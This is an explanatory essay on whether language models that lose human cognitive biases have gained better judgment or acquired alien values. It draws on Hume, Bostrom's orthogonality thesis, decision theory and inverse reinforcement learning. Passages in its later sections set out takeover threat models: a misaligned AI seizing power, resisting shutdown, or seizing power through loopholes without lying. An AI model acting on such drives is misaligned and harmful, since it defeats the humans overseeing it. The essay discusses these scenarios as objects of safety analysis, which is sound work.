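# Does an AI that loses human cognitive biases have alien values, or only better judgment?

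## Cognitive biases and how a language model can lose them

Large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Psychologists have catalogued people's systematic mistakes in judgment since the 1970s. Researchers now give language models the same test questions psychologists used on people, and on some questions newer models make fewer of the human mistakes than older ones did. A model that stops making a human mistake may only have become better at the task, or it may also have come to differ from people in a more important way, such as in its aims.

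Suppose a newer language model differs from an older one in two ways. When a witness says that a blue taxi fled an accident, the older model accepts the report without considering how rare blue taxis are in that city, while the newer one correctly factors in their rarity. In the second case, a stranger has ten dollars to split and offers the model one. If the model refuses, neither gets anything. The older model refuses and the newer one accepts. Many people would respond as the older model does in both cases, so a researcher could classify both changes as the loss of a human bias, even though refusing the dollar may not be a mistake. A person who refuses may know that one dollar is more than none and care more about not rewarding an insult.

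### What makes something a bias

A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgments or choices to depart from a stated standard in the same direction, rather than at random. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, describes rationality in its narrow sense as adherence to a set of normative standards, but this definition doesn't specify which. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve language models. They judge beliefs by Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and choices by expected utility theory, in which an agent picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value to it, weighted by their probabilities.

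The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the taxi case from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city, 85 percent of the cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Blue. The court tests the witness and finds that he names the colour correctly 80 percent of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

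Imagine 100 such accidents, with cabs drawn at random from the city. In 15 of them the cab is Blue, and the witness correctly says "Blue" in 12. In the other 85 the cab is Green, and he wrongly says "Blue" in 17. So he says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times, and 12/29 is about 41 percent. Bayes' law gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of Blue = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.15 / 0.85) = 12 / 17

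The first bracket measures how strongly the testimony favours Blue, and the second is the base rate, or how common Blue cabs were to begin with. Most people ignore the second. Across several hundred subjects and slightly different versions of the problem, the most common answer and the median were both 80 percent. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, swapped the colours and gave the problem mainly to university applicants as part of their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try. Thirty-six percent answered exactly 80, and only about 10 percent gave an answer close to 41.

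She argues that people leave out the base rate because it seems irrelevant to them. In an earlier experiment she describes, subjects chose between three written arguments: that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half of them chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument, that both mattered, was one of the options. That looks like a false belief about evidence, and nobody in these studies had any stake in the cab being Blue.

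Critics have disputed even this clear-cut case. The answer of 41 percent assumes that the guilty cab is a random draw from the city's cabs, and it would change if Blue cabs did most of the night driving. It also assumes something about how witnesses arrive at their reports. In a related puzzle about guessing people's professions from short descriptions, base-rate neglect disappeared once subjects drew the descriptions blindly from an urn and could see that the draw was random. So part of the "bias" may lie in how people understand the question. But these disputes are all about facts, and more facts would settle them. This report uses the term "belief-based task" for a test that has a correct answer given the evidence.

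A preference-based task tests what the chooser wants, or how it weighs risk, time or other people, so the "correct" answer depends on assumptions about the chooser's goals. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models for eight biases, illustrates one of them with a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. It counts the sure 100 as the biased choice because the gamble pays 150 on average. But a higher average settles the choice only for someone who is indifferent to risk. Suppose a player owns 60 coins and each doubling of her money is worth the same to her (logarithmic utility). The sure thing leaves her with 160 coins. The gamble leaves her with either 260 or 10, which is worth about as much to her as having 135 for certain. Under expected utility theory, she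 should therefore take the sure 100.

Some preference-based tasks ask for less than that. Kahneman and Tversky gave people an imaginary $1,000 and offered them either $500 more for certain or a coin toss for another $1,000. Most took the $500. Then they gave the same people $2,000 and offered either a certain loss of $500 or a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing, and now most preferred the toss. The two problems are the same in terms of where the chooser ends up: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Switching between them breaks expected utility theory whatever the person's taste for risk. (It does so on the assumption that only the final sum matters to her, which someone who hates losing as such might reject.)

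Whether refusing the one-dollar offer is an error depends even more on what we assume about the person's ends. It is an error by the standard of *homo economicus*, the textbook agent that is consistent and cares only about its own payoff, but not for someone with a social preference, who cares about fairness, reciprocity or other people's payoffs as ends of her own.

The same caution applies to reports of biases in models. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) proposes ways to defend three alleged biases as reasonable behaviour, including anchoring in code that models write. But he accepts that models do change their choice between two disease programmes depending on whether the question counts deaths or lives saved, and that this is undesirable.

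### Beliefs, means and ends

"Rational" has two senses here. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, which the cab problem tests. Instrumental rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013), whatever those ends are. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason can also criticise the ends themselves.

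A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as the enjoyment of chocolate. People want other things as a means to an end. A LessWrong wiki entry, *terminal vs instrumental*, uses the example of getting into a car, which people want because they want to be somewhere else. It is unclear how far the idea of a terminal value fits language models, and according to the companion entry *terminal value*, it doesn't usefully apply to all AIs. In this report, what a model "wants" means roughly what its choices steer towards across many situations.

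A model may start accepting insulting offers for two different reasons. It may have cared only about money all along and become better at getting it, which would be a gain in instrumental rationality. Or it may once have given weight to fairness and stopped.

### How a model is made, and where a bias could get in or out

Developers usually build a model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that did come next. The result is called a base model.

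Human biases can enter here, because the text is full of them. Knipper and colleagues note that models trained on human writing tend to reflect human-like biases. But the text also contains corrections of those biases. A base model's training data presumably includes both people who get the cab problem wrong and textbooks that solve it, and training rewards the model for predicting whichever answer comes next in a given document.

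The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, human ratings or checked answers. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Then people compare pairs of its answers, a separate program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers that program scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result is what this report calls a conversational model.

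A bias can survive this stage or even grow in it. If a rater thinks the answer to the cab problem is 80 percent, she will mark down the correct answer of 41 percent, and the procedure may not catch her mistake. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on tasks without a checkable answer, rewards built from human preferences absorb biases tied to the raters' backgrounds, with no mechanism to correct them. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) raises the possibility that some biases in models come from similar questions and answers in the fine-tuning data. A careful rater with an answer key would tend to reduce a model's bias instead.

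In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more to a model's biases. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own sets of example instructions and on each other's, repeating each combination with three random seeds. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data, so the researchers conclude that pretraining is the main influence on the biases.

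In one test of whether a conclusion's plausibility affects how a model judges the argument for it, the OLMo base model scored 0.00 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.53 after its original fine-tuning. T5's score rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that fine-tuning brought out a tendency the base models already had. That may be right, but a base model that barely follows the question and answers at random would also score about zero. The experiment is better evidence that pretraining determines which biases a model ends up with than that a base model already reasons in a biased way. It also covers only small models fine-tuned on example answers, not on human ratings.

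A third stage has become standard for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In this stage, a fixed check replaces the rater. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as binary feedback on whether the answer is correct, in contrast to the learned reward of the human-feedback stage. *K2-Think* (2025) reports fine-tuning one such model on examples, then training it on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

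This is the most obvious place for base-rate neglect to disappear. If the training set includes the cab problem or anything like it, the model is rewarded for answering 41 percent rather than 80 percent. The insulting offer has no answer key, unless someone writes one that marks "take the larger sum" as correct. Training could still affect the model's response to it indirectly. After thousands of exercises with a correct numerical answer, a model might treat the offer as another exercise and accept it because one is greater than zero.

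The model's written reasoning may not show whether that happened. The reward in this stage depends on the final answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that such rewards alone don't ensure that the written reasoning produces the answer.

Bini and colleagues found that, among the GPT-4-era models they tested, the more advanced ones gave more correct answers to belief-based questions but more human-like answers to preference-based ones. They suspect that more data and computing power explain the better beliefs and that human feedback explains the human-like preferences, but they tested neither explanation. If both are right, we can infer little about one kind of task from the loss of a bias in the other.

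### Three readings of a lost bias

Suppose a model shows a human bias and its successor doesn't. Training may have corrected an error, so that the successor's estimates fit the evidence better while its aims are unchanged. This is the natural interpretation for the cab problem, which has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

Another possibility is that the system's goals have changed. Perhaps the older model gave weight to fairness and the newer one pursues its own payoff. Training meant to teach the model to calculate correctly may also have taught it to treat dealings with people as calculations. This could be misgeneralization, in which a model acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil.

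The model may also now answer as a different sort of person. A base model has learned to continue text by all sorts of people, from statisticians to people who are bad at statistics. Fine-tuning settles it into something like a single character, usually a careful and well-read one. If that character answers 41 percent and takes the dollar, the change may be in whom the model imitates by default, and its knowledge of everyone else may be intact. Researchers can check this by asking the model to answer as ordinary people would and comparing the results with real people's answers. How closely the two distributions match is the model's simulation fidelity. One known failure is the hyper-accuracy distortion, in which the ordinary people a model simulates give better answers than real ones do.

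When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, the models' answers became modestly more rational in both kinds of task. The models had no further training, so at least part of what a bias test measures depends on the role a model has at the time. This doesn't show that roles explain the differences between models. A person given the same instruction would probably shift a little too.

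The readings lead to different predictions. If the newer model accepts the dollar because its role has changed, it should refuse again when asked to answer as someone else. If its aims have changed, it should still prefer money when making its own choices, under many different descriptions and in tasks that look nothing like the original game, even if it can describe what an offended person would do. For a model that plays one role nearly all the time, it isn't clear that much of this difference remains.

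This matters to the debate about whether models trained on human text will keep human values. Some people hope they will, since the text is full of those values. They worry when a model loses a human habit of thought, because whatever removed the habit might remove the values next. Others reply that human writing includes statistics textbooks, so a model that learns from all of it ought to drop the mistakes. That reply is convincing for the taxi problem but less so for the refused dollar, because no textbook can show that the person who refused was wrong. Keeping every human bias wouldn't make a model safe either, since people with terrible aims also neglect base rates.

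## Whether rationality says anything about goals

If people can have terrible aims whether or not they neglect base rates, then how well someone reasons seems separate from what they want. If so, we learn nothing about a model's values when it stops neglecting base rates. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed. Their arguments apply fairly well to models, but they support a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from them.

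### Hume on reason and desire

The classic case for the separation comes from David Hume. Many philosophers before him thought that reason and passion competed for control of a person, and that reason should win. Mattey's commentary on Hume, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces that view back to Plato and the Stoics. In the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* with the same title, Hume replied that the two can't compete because reason alone can't motivate anyone. Reason works out what is true and what causes what. The total of a merchant's accounts, for example, matters to him only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. A desire doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false, any more than thirst can. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

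Hume accepted that people call a desire unreasonable in two situations: when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and when the person chooses means that won't achieve it. Even then, he thought, the mistake is in the judgment, not the desire. Without such a mistake, he thought, no desire is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

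Base-rate neglect is a mistake of judgment in this sense, but refusing the one-dollar offer isn't. Hume counts resentment among the basic human instincts and describes wanting someone who has injured him to be punished, whatever the effect on his own interests. A person who gives up a dollar so that a stingy stranger loses nine has that desire and acts on it effectively.

On Hume's view, correcting a mistake can still change some desires. He says he may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but the longing stops once someone convinces him that he was wrong. So a model could lose a bias and start pursuing quite different things solely because its beliefs changed. Hume's argument covers only terminal values, such as the wish for pleasant tastes behind the longing for the fruit.

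He also noticed that people mistake calm desires for reason, because neither comes with much feeling. People could easily make the same mistake about a language model. Putting the dollar ahead of punishing the insult is a preference, even if the model may sound as though it is only reasoning when it explains in an even tone that a dollar is more than nothing.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the corresponding claim about machines and called it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, with minor exceptions, any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal, his term for a terminal value. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only goal, because the search for a good plan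 works the same way whatever the plan is for. One exception is a very simple system, which may lack the memory for complicated goals. Another is a system that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be unintelligent, which probably won't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is cruel, do motivate people on their own. A machine might still have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, points out that he answers critics by appealing to overwhelming and stable final goals, and that he claims only that someone could program a machine to have them.

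The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It implies that if a model reasons better than its predecessor, it does not follow that its values have changed, or that they have improved. But the thesis does not show how often reasoning and values change together when a company trains a model. Height and weight are correlated, even though a tall person can be light. The thesis therefore cannot show that a particular model's values came through its training unchanged.

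Bostrom argues that good reasoners will tend to keep their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it still wants it later. He lists exceptions, one of which bears on the refused dollar. An agent may benefit from adopting a new final goal that others can see, such as honouring its commitments, because they will then trust it with better deals. By the same logic, an agent that cared only about money could gain by coming to resent insulting offers, if the people making them knew about it, so clear thinking could lead it to acquire a human-looking value.

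### Consistency leaves goals open

Expected utility theory represents an agent's beliefs and ends separately, its beliefs as probabilities and its ends as utilities, the values it puts on outcomes. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home has a utility of 100. If the agent believes the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the agent should go.

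If a surveyor persuades her that the chance is only 40 percent, the boat's expected value is 92, and she should stay. She should also stay if she ignores the surveyor but grows fonder of her friends, so that home is worth 120. Her beliefs changed in the first case and her values in the second, but a neighbour who knew only that she had cancelled the trip couldn't tell which had changed.

Like the neighbour, a researcher who sees a newer model answer differently from an older one often can't tell whether the difference lies in beliefs or goals. She can learn more by giving the models more than one choice. If the traveller were offered another boat that everyone agreed had an even chance, he would go if he had lost faith in the first boat, but not if he had grown fonder of home.

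Thoma stresses that decision theory does not prescribe an agent's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls it a minimal account of rationality for much the same reason. If the wording no longer affects a newer model's choice between the two disease programmes, the model has become more consistent, but it might be either eager to save lives or indifferent to them.

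Even judging consistency requires some view about goals. Suppose a model accepts one dollar out of ten when a coin toss sets the split, but refuses the same dollar when a person sets it. The model seems to prefer a dollar to nothing and also nothing to a dollar. The contradiction disappears if "a dollar from a coin toss" and "a dollar from someone who kept nine" are different outcomes. Thoma explains the worry that contradictions can always be removed by distinguishing outcomes in this way. An agent who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c has circular preferences, but the circle disappears if "a rather than b" and "a rather than c" count as different outcomes. If we allow every such distinction, the axioms of the theory rule out almost nothing. The philosopher John Broome's remedy is to add that some differences are irrational to care about. That seems right, but deciding which differences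 those are requires a judgment about goals.

If a model's choices satisfy the axioms, a researcher can calculate a utility function that fits them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, such a function need not represent the agent's real desires, even if it is often the best explanation of the choices. If a language model is playing a role, the function may describe only that role.

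### Whether good reasoners would agree about morality

Broome's remedy leaves room for the view that reason can criticise goals directly. Kant, the most famous philosopher to take this view, held that the moral law binds all rational beings simply because they are rational. If something like this is true, better reasoning might lead agents toward shared moral conclusions, and a model that loses its biases might also improve morally.

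Derek Parfit, in an example Bostrom quotes, describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the suffering as much as anyone would. He needn't have any false beliefs, and his preferences can be consistent. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, and this seems plausible because nothing about Tuesdays could justify the difference.

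A selfish person treats his own pain as important and a stranger's as unimportant, although he knows that they feel much the same. Thomas Nagel compared ignoring other people's interests with ignoring one's own future, and thought both were contrary to reason. On this view, some human habits, such as caring less about suffering far away, may be moral mistakes that nobody should want a model to keep.

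A follower of Hume can answer that the selfish person does see a difference between the pains, since one of them is his, and that calling this difference arbitrary only expresses a concern he doesn't share. Bostrom's reply is more useful for thinking about AI because it grants nearly everything to Hume's opponents. It allows that the man with the Tuesday quirk may be irrational, and that there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them. The man could still be a brilliant planner, and a machine could be brilliant at achieving its goals while lacking the faculty needed to understand moral facts. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes rational choice as choice that responds properly to reasons, and people who use the word that way can deny that such a machine is rational, but it would be just as dangerous.

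This shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed, not that it never happens. Language models may be more likely to converge than sand-counting machines, since they learn from a great deal of human moral argument. But if a model became kinder after thinking harder, it would be difficult to know whether the cause was reason or the arguments in its training text. The cab problem wouldn't help settle this, because a system can solve it without responding to any moral reason.

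### Shared and lost biases as evidence

Good reasoning may be evidence about values even if it guarantees nothing about them, just as a Glasgow accent is good evidence, but not proof, that someone grew up in Glasgow.

Some writers in online debates about AI risk treat cognitive biases as this kind of clue. They say that language models pick up many of the same biases as people, and that this is one sign among several that the models are human-like minds. They reason that models "distill human cognition". In machine learning, distillation means training one network on the outputs of another so that it behaves similarly, and here the outputs are human writing. If models also copy how people search for plans, they may pick up human values too, because people weigh up what is good while they work out what is possible.

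Opponents reply that whatever makes people intelligent may be largely separate from whatever gives them their values, so a model could acquire one without the other. They add that a good enough predictor could match human text without thinking like a human. Even a keen supporter of the idea concedes that being human-like doesn't make a model safe, since people aren't reliably aligned with one another. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* similarly concedes that hypothetical AIs that work like brains would need good prosocial motives, and that how to produce those motives is an unsolved problem. It isn't obvious that human biases such as base-rate neglect would help solve it.

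If finding a human bias in a model would raise our confidence that the model is human-like, then not finding it must lower that confidence. This follows because, under the rules of probability, our present confidence has to be an average of what it would be if we found the bias and what it would be if we didn't, each weighted by how likely that result is.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes a similar complaint. Some people took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a sign that alignment is hard. He thinks they should also take the absence of more such incidents as a sign that it is easier than they feared.

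The two effects needn't be equally strong, however, so even if a shared bias is weak evidence, a missing one may not be. Suppose 99 percent of human-like models would show a certain bias, and 90 percent of alien ones would too, because both learned from the same text. We would then learn almost nothing from finding the bias. But only 1 percent of human-like models would lack it, against 10 percent of alien ones, so its absence would favour the alien hypothesis by ten to one.

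The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the loss is under each hypothesis, and that varies a lot between biases. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.2 that a new model has alien values, meaning terminal values very different from people's. The model no longer makes an arithmetic mistake that its predecessor shared with people. Training with answer keys would probably have this effect whatever the model's values were, so let the chance of it be 0.95 if the values are alien and 0.90 if they are human-like. By Bayes' law, the probability of alien values is now

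(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

It has barely moved. Suppose instead that the model has stopped refusing insulting offers, and that the chance of this is 0.6 if its values are alien but only 0.2 if they are human-like. Then the probability is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

That is more than double the starting figure. If the model had kept refusing, the same assumptions would have lowered the probability to about 0.11.

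The jump to 0.43 comes entirely from the gap between 0.6 and 0.2. Real figures for those two chances would be hard to find, and they would depend on how the developer trained the model. If the training examples marked "take the larger sum" as correct, even a model with human-like values would probably learn to give that answer, and the chances might be 0.95 and 0.90 again. Counting lost biases doesn't solve this problem. Ten independent losses like the arithmetic one would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.30. If a single improvement in calculation caused all ten, they wouldn't be independent, and the nine after the first would add very little evidence.

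### How human-like a safe AI has to be

A high probability of alien values is alarming only if alien values are dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they are. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, anything like current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training. Such an AI's ideal world would be one that people would find worthless. A superintelligent AI built with these methods would be able to take over and create that world, and would therefore do so.

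Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, isn't sure about the strange drives but finds them plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which gave people all sorts of desires and no direct desire to spread their genes. Carlsmith points out that people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection couldn't aim their desires at it. A language model picks up concepts such as honesty from text early in its training, which makes it more likely that its motives will involve them. (It could of course know what honesty means and not care about it.)

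His main objection is that the argument assumes an AI's motives must be exactly right. He accepts this for an AI that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can, because a small flaw in its values could ruin everything. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that also leads to honest behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts lead to the same behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes no person would make, yet they recognise most new pictures of cats.

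The comparison with image classifiers is weakest where an AI has a reason to look for loopholes, because a classifier has no goal that would lead it to get round its own concept of a cat. An AI that is determined to achieve a long-term goal but won't lie might find a way to seize power without lying. Carlsmith discusses this problem but doesn't claim to have solved it. He also accepts that alien motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he calls the prospect of depending on such motives extremely scary. He agrees that alien motives would be bad news, but rejects the claim that they are enough to doom us.

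In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith also considered the opposite possibility, that models are fairly human-like because developers draw the assistant's character out of human text. He didn't find this wholly reassuring, since few people would trust a human with unlimited power either.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a model that kept every human bias could still have alien drives, and losing base-rate neglect would matter mainly because it would make the model better at getting what it wants. On Carlsmith's view, losing a habit matters if that habit helped keep the model from going rogue, and base-rate neglect plainly didn't.

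Some habits that look like errors might instead reflect an agent's values. Carlsmith's example of the right kind of motive is an agent that refuses to tell a lie now even though refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. The refusal is a mistake if the agent's goal is to tell as few lies as possible. Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AIs will tend to shed this sort of inconsistency, because an inconsistent agent can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves it back where it began. Carlsmith doubts this. The theorems behind the argument don't involve time, so an agent's preferences could be consistent at every moment and still change from one moment to the next. Being open to such trades may also do an agent little harm compared with lacking energy or charisma. A developer who scored the refusal as an error could still train it away.

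## Biases that may be part of what people value

A developer who wants to train away errors but keep values has to tell them apart. This is easy for the cab problem but harder for the agent that refuses to tell one lie to prevent five. Welfare economists faced the same difficulty before language models existed. They usually judge how well off people are by whether people get what they prefer, and infer those preferences from choices. But psychologists showed that the same person will choose differently depending on details that seem irrelevant to her interests.

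### Preference purification

Many economists treat such inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly, and they count her as better off when she gets that. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a version of this method, calls it preference purification.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification rests on a false picture of the mind. They discuss Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's well-known example of a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever food stands out most on the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want the director to arrange the counter so that customers end up better off by their own judgment, meaning the judgment they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete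 self-control.

Suppose a customer called Joe takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but without his limitations. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health to him, and if they don't, he has no ranking of the two foods. He still feels Joe's pull towards the food at the front, and Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of reasoning that he would break by following it. So even a perfect reasoner's choice might depend on which food is at the front.

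Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" who has complete and consistent preferences but can act only through Joe's faulty psychology. No psychologist has explained how such an agent would work. Some economists identify it with the slow, reflective side of the mind. Infante and colleagues reply that this side evolved later, as a helper for the fast, automatic side, so there is little reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own.

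They do accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. We can call this a mistake because everyone would rank the tariffs by price, whereas there is no similar agreed ranking of cake and fruit.

Defenders of purification can answer that they don't need an inner agent. (*On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2016), a reply to Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it attacks.) By Joe's purified preferences, defenders might mean only those he would have if his attitudes were consistent and otherwise changed as little as possible. This avoids the strange psychology, but it doesn't always give one answer. Joe would be consistent if he always took the cake or always took the fruit, and the two changes might be equally small.

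*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that economists who infer what is good for people from their choices make one of two assumptions. Some assume that the preferences that matter for welfare don't depend on context. Others assume consumer sovereignty, which roughly means that a person's own choices decide what is good for them. The two assumptions conflict when a person's choices depend on context.

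### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even a complete record of Joe's behaviour would not be enough for economists to work out both what he wants and where he goes wrong. The same limit applies to inverse reinforcement learning, in which machine learning researchers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

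They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation, so

p(R) = π

An observer sees π and wants to know R. Suppose Joe has to choose between cake and fruit and takes the cake. At least three descriptions fit:

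| What Joe wants | How he chooses | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cake 1, fruit 0 | Takes the option with the highest number | Takes the cake |
| Cake −1, fruit 0 | Takes the option with the lowest number | Takes the cake |
| Cake 0, fruit 0 | Takes the cake whatever the numbers are | Takes the cake |

In the first row Joe likes cake and is rational. In the second he hates cake and is perfectly anti-rational, so he always does what he least wants. The second row works for any person and any number of choices. Define the opposite planner, −p, as the one that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give it the opposite reward and the two reversals cancel:

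(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Researchers already knew that behaviour can fit more than one goal, but if an agent is rational, they can remove most of the ambiguity by watching it in enough different environments. Watching Joe in more environments wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

An AI that tries to serve Joe could serve him badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, from work on corrupted reward signals, about the shortfall between what an agent achieves and what it could have achieved. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function compatible with everything Joe does on which its shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible AI.

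A preference for simpler explanations does little to rule out the anti-rational Joe, absurd as he seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. By this measure the anti-rational Joe is hardly more complicated than the rational one, since a programmer only has to add two minus signs.

A description in which Joe wants nothing is even simpler. Any correct description of his planner and reward yields his policy in one short step, so no description can be much simpler than the policy itself. To describe a Joe who wants nothing, a programmer writes down the policy and adds a line saying that Joe follows it regardless. The line could instead say that Joe wants to do exactly what he does, in which case he has no biases. A realistic description has to include much more, such as how far an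 irrelevant number can shift what Joe would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the silly descriptions over the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly ones are close to the minimum length, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible one is longer. Even without that proof, simplicity can't be used to distinguish Joe's wants from their opposites, because putting minus signs on both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and adds almost no length.

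Breaking the tie takes an assumption about people that doesn't come from watching them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. For example, we might assume that people are usually bad at getting what they want only in certain known ways, or that hardly anyone wants to be in pain. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that people choose well apart from random slips. That rules out the anti-rational Joe, but it also makes someone who makes the same mistake every time seem to want the result.

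Looking inside the agent may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits either goal. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could check whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because they were good or because they were bad. But we would need to know what the parts of the program stand for, which is hard to establish for a brain.

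Nobody seriously believes in the anti-rational Joe, because everyone shares the assumptions that rule him out. Biases are harder to judge when people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which of two choices was rational. A researcher who finds that a language model has stopped showing a bias therefore needs to say which assumptions make that behaviour a bias.

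### Four disputed biases

**Loss aversion** is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students were given the mug and then asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the students who chose and $7.12 among those who sold.

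Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the gap looks like an error. But Infante and colleagues point out that we still don't know whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the non-owners' $3.12 is too low. Some aversion to loss, though, looks like a value. A widow makes no mistake if she refuses to sell her house for more than she would ever have paid for it because she minds losing it.

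Whether a bias is a mistake or part of what a person values matters when someone else has to choose for them. Infante and colleagues discuss a method proposed for doctors treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The doctor estimates how much loss aversion affected the patient's answers, then chooses as if she had none. If losing her sight really would hurt the patient more than an equally large improvement would help her, the doctor has ignored something she cares about. Infante and colleagues accept tidying up inconsistent answers so that a doctor can use them, but they reject the claim that the tidy version is what the patient wanted all along.

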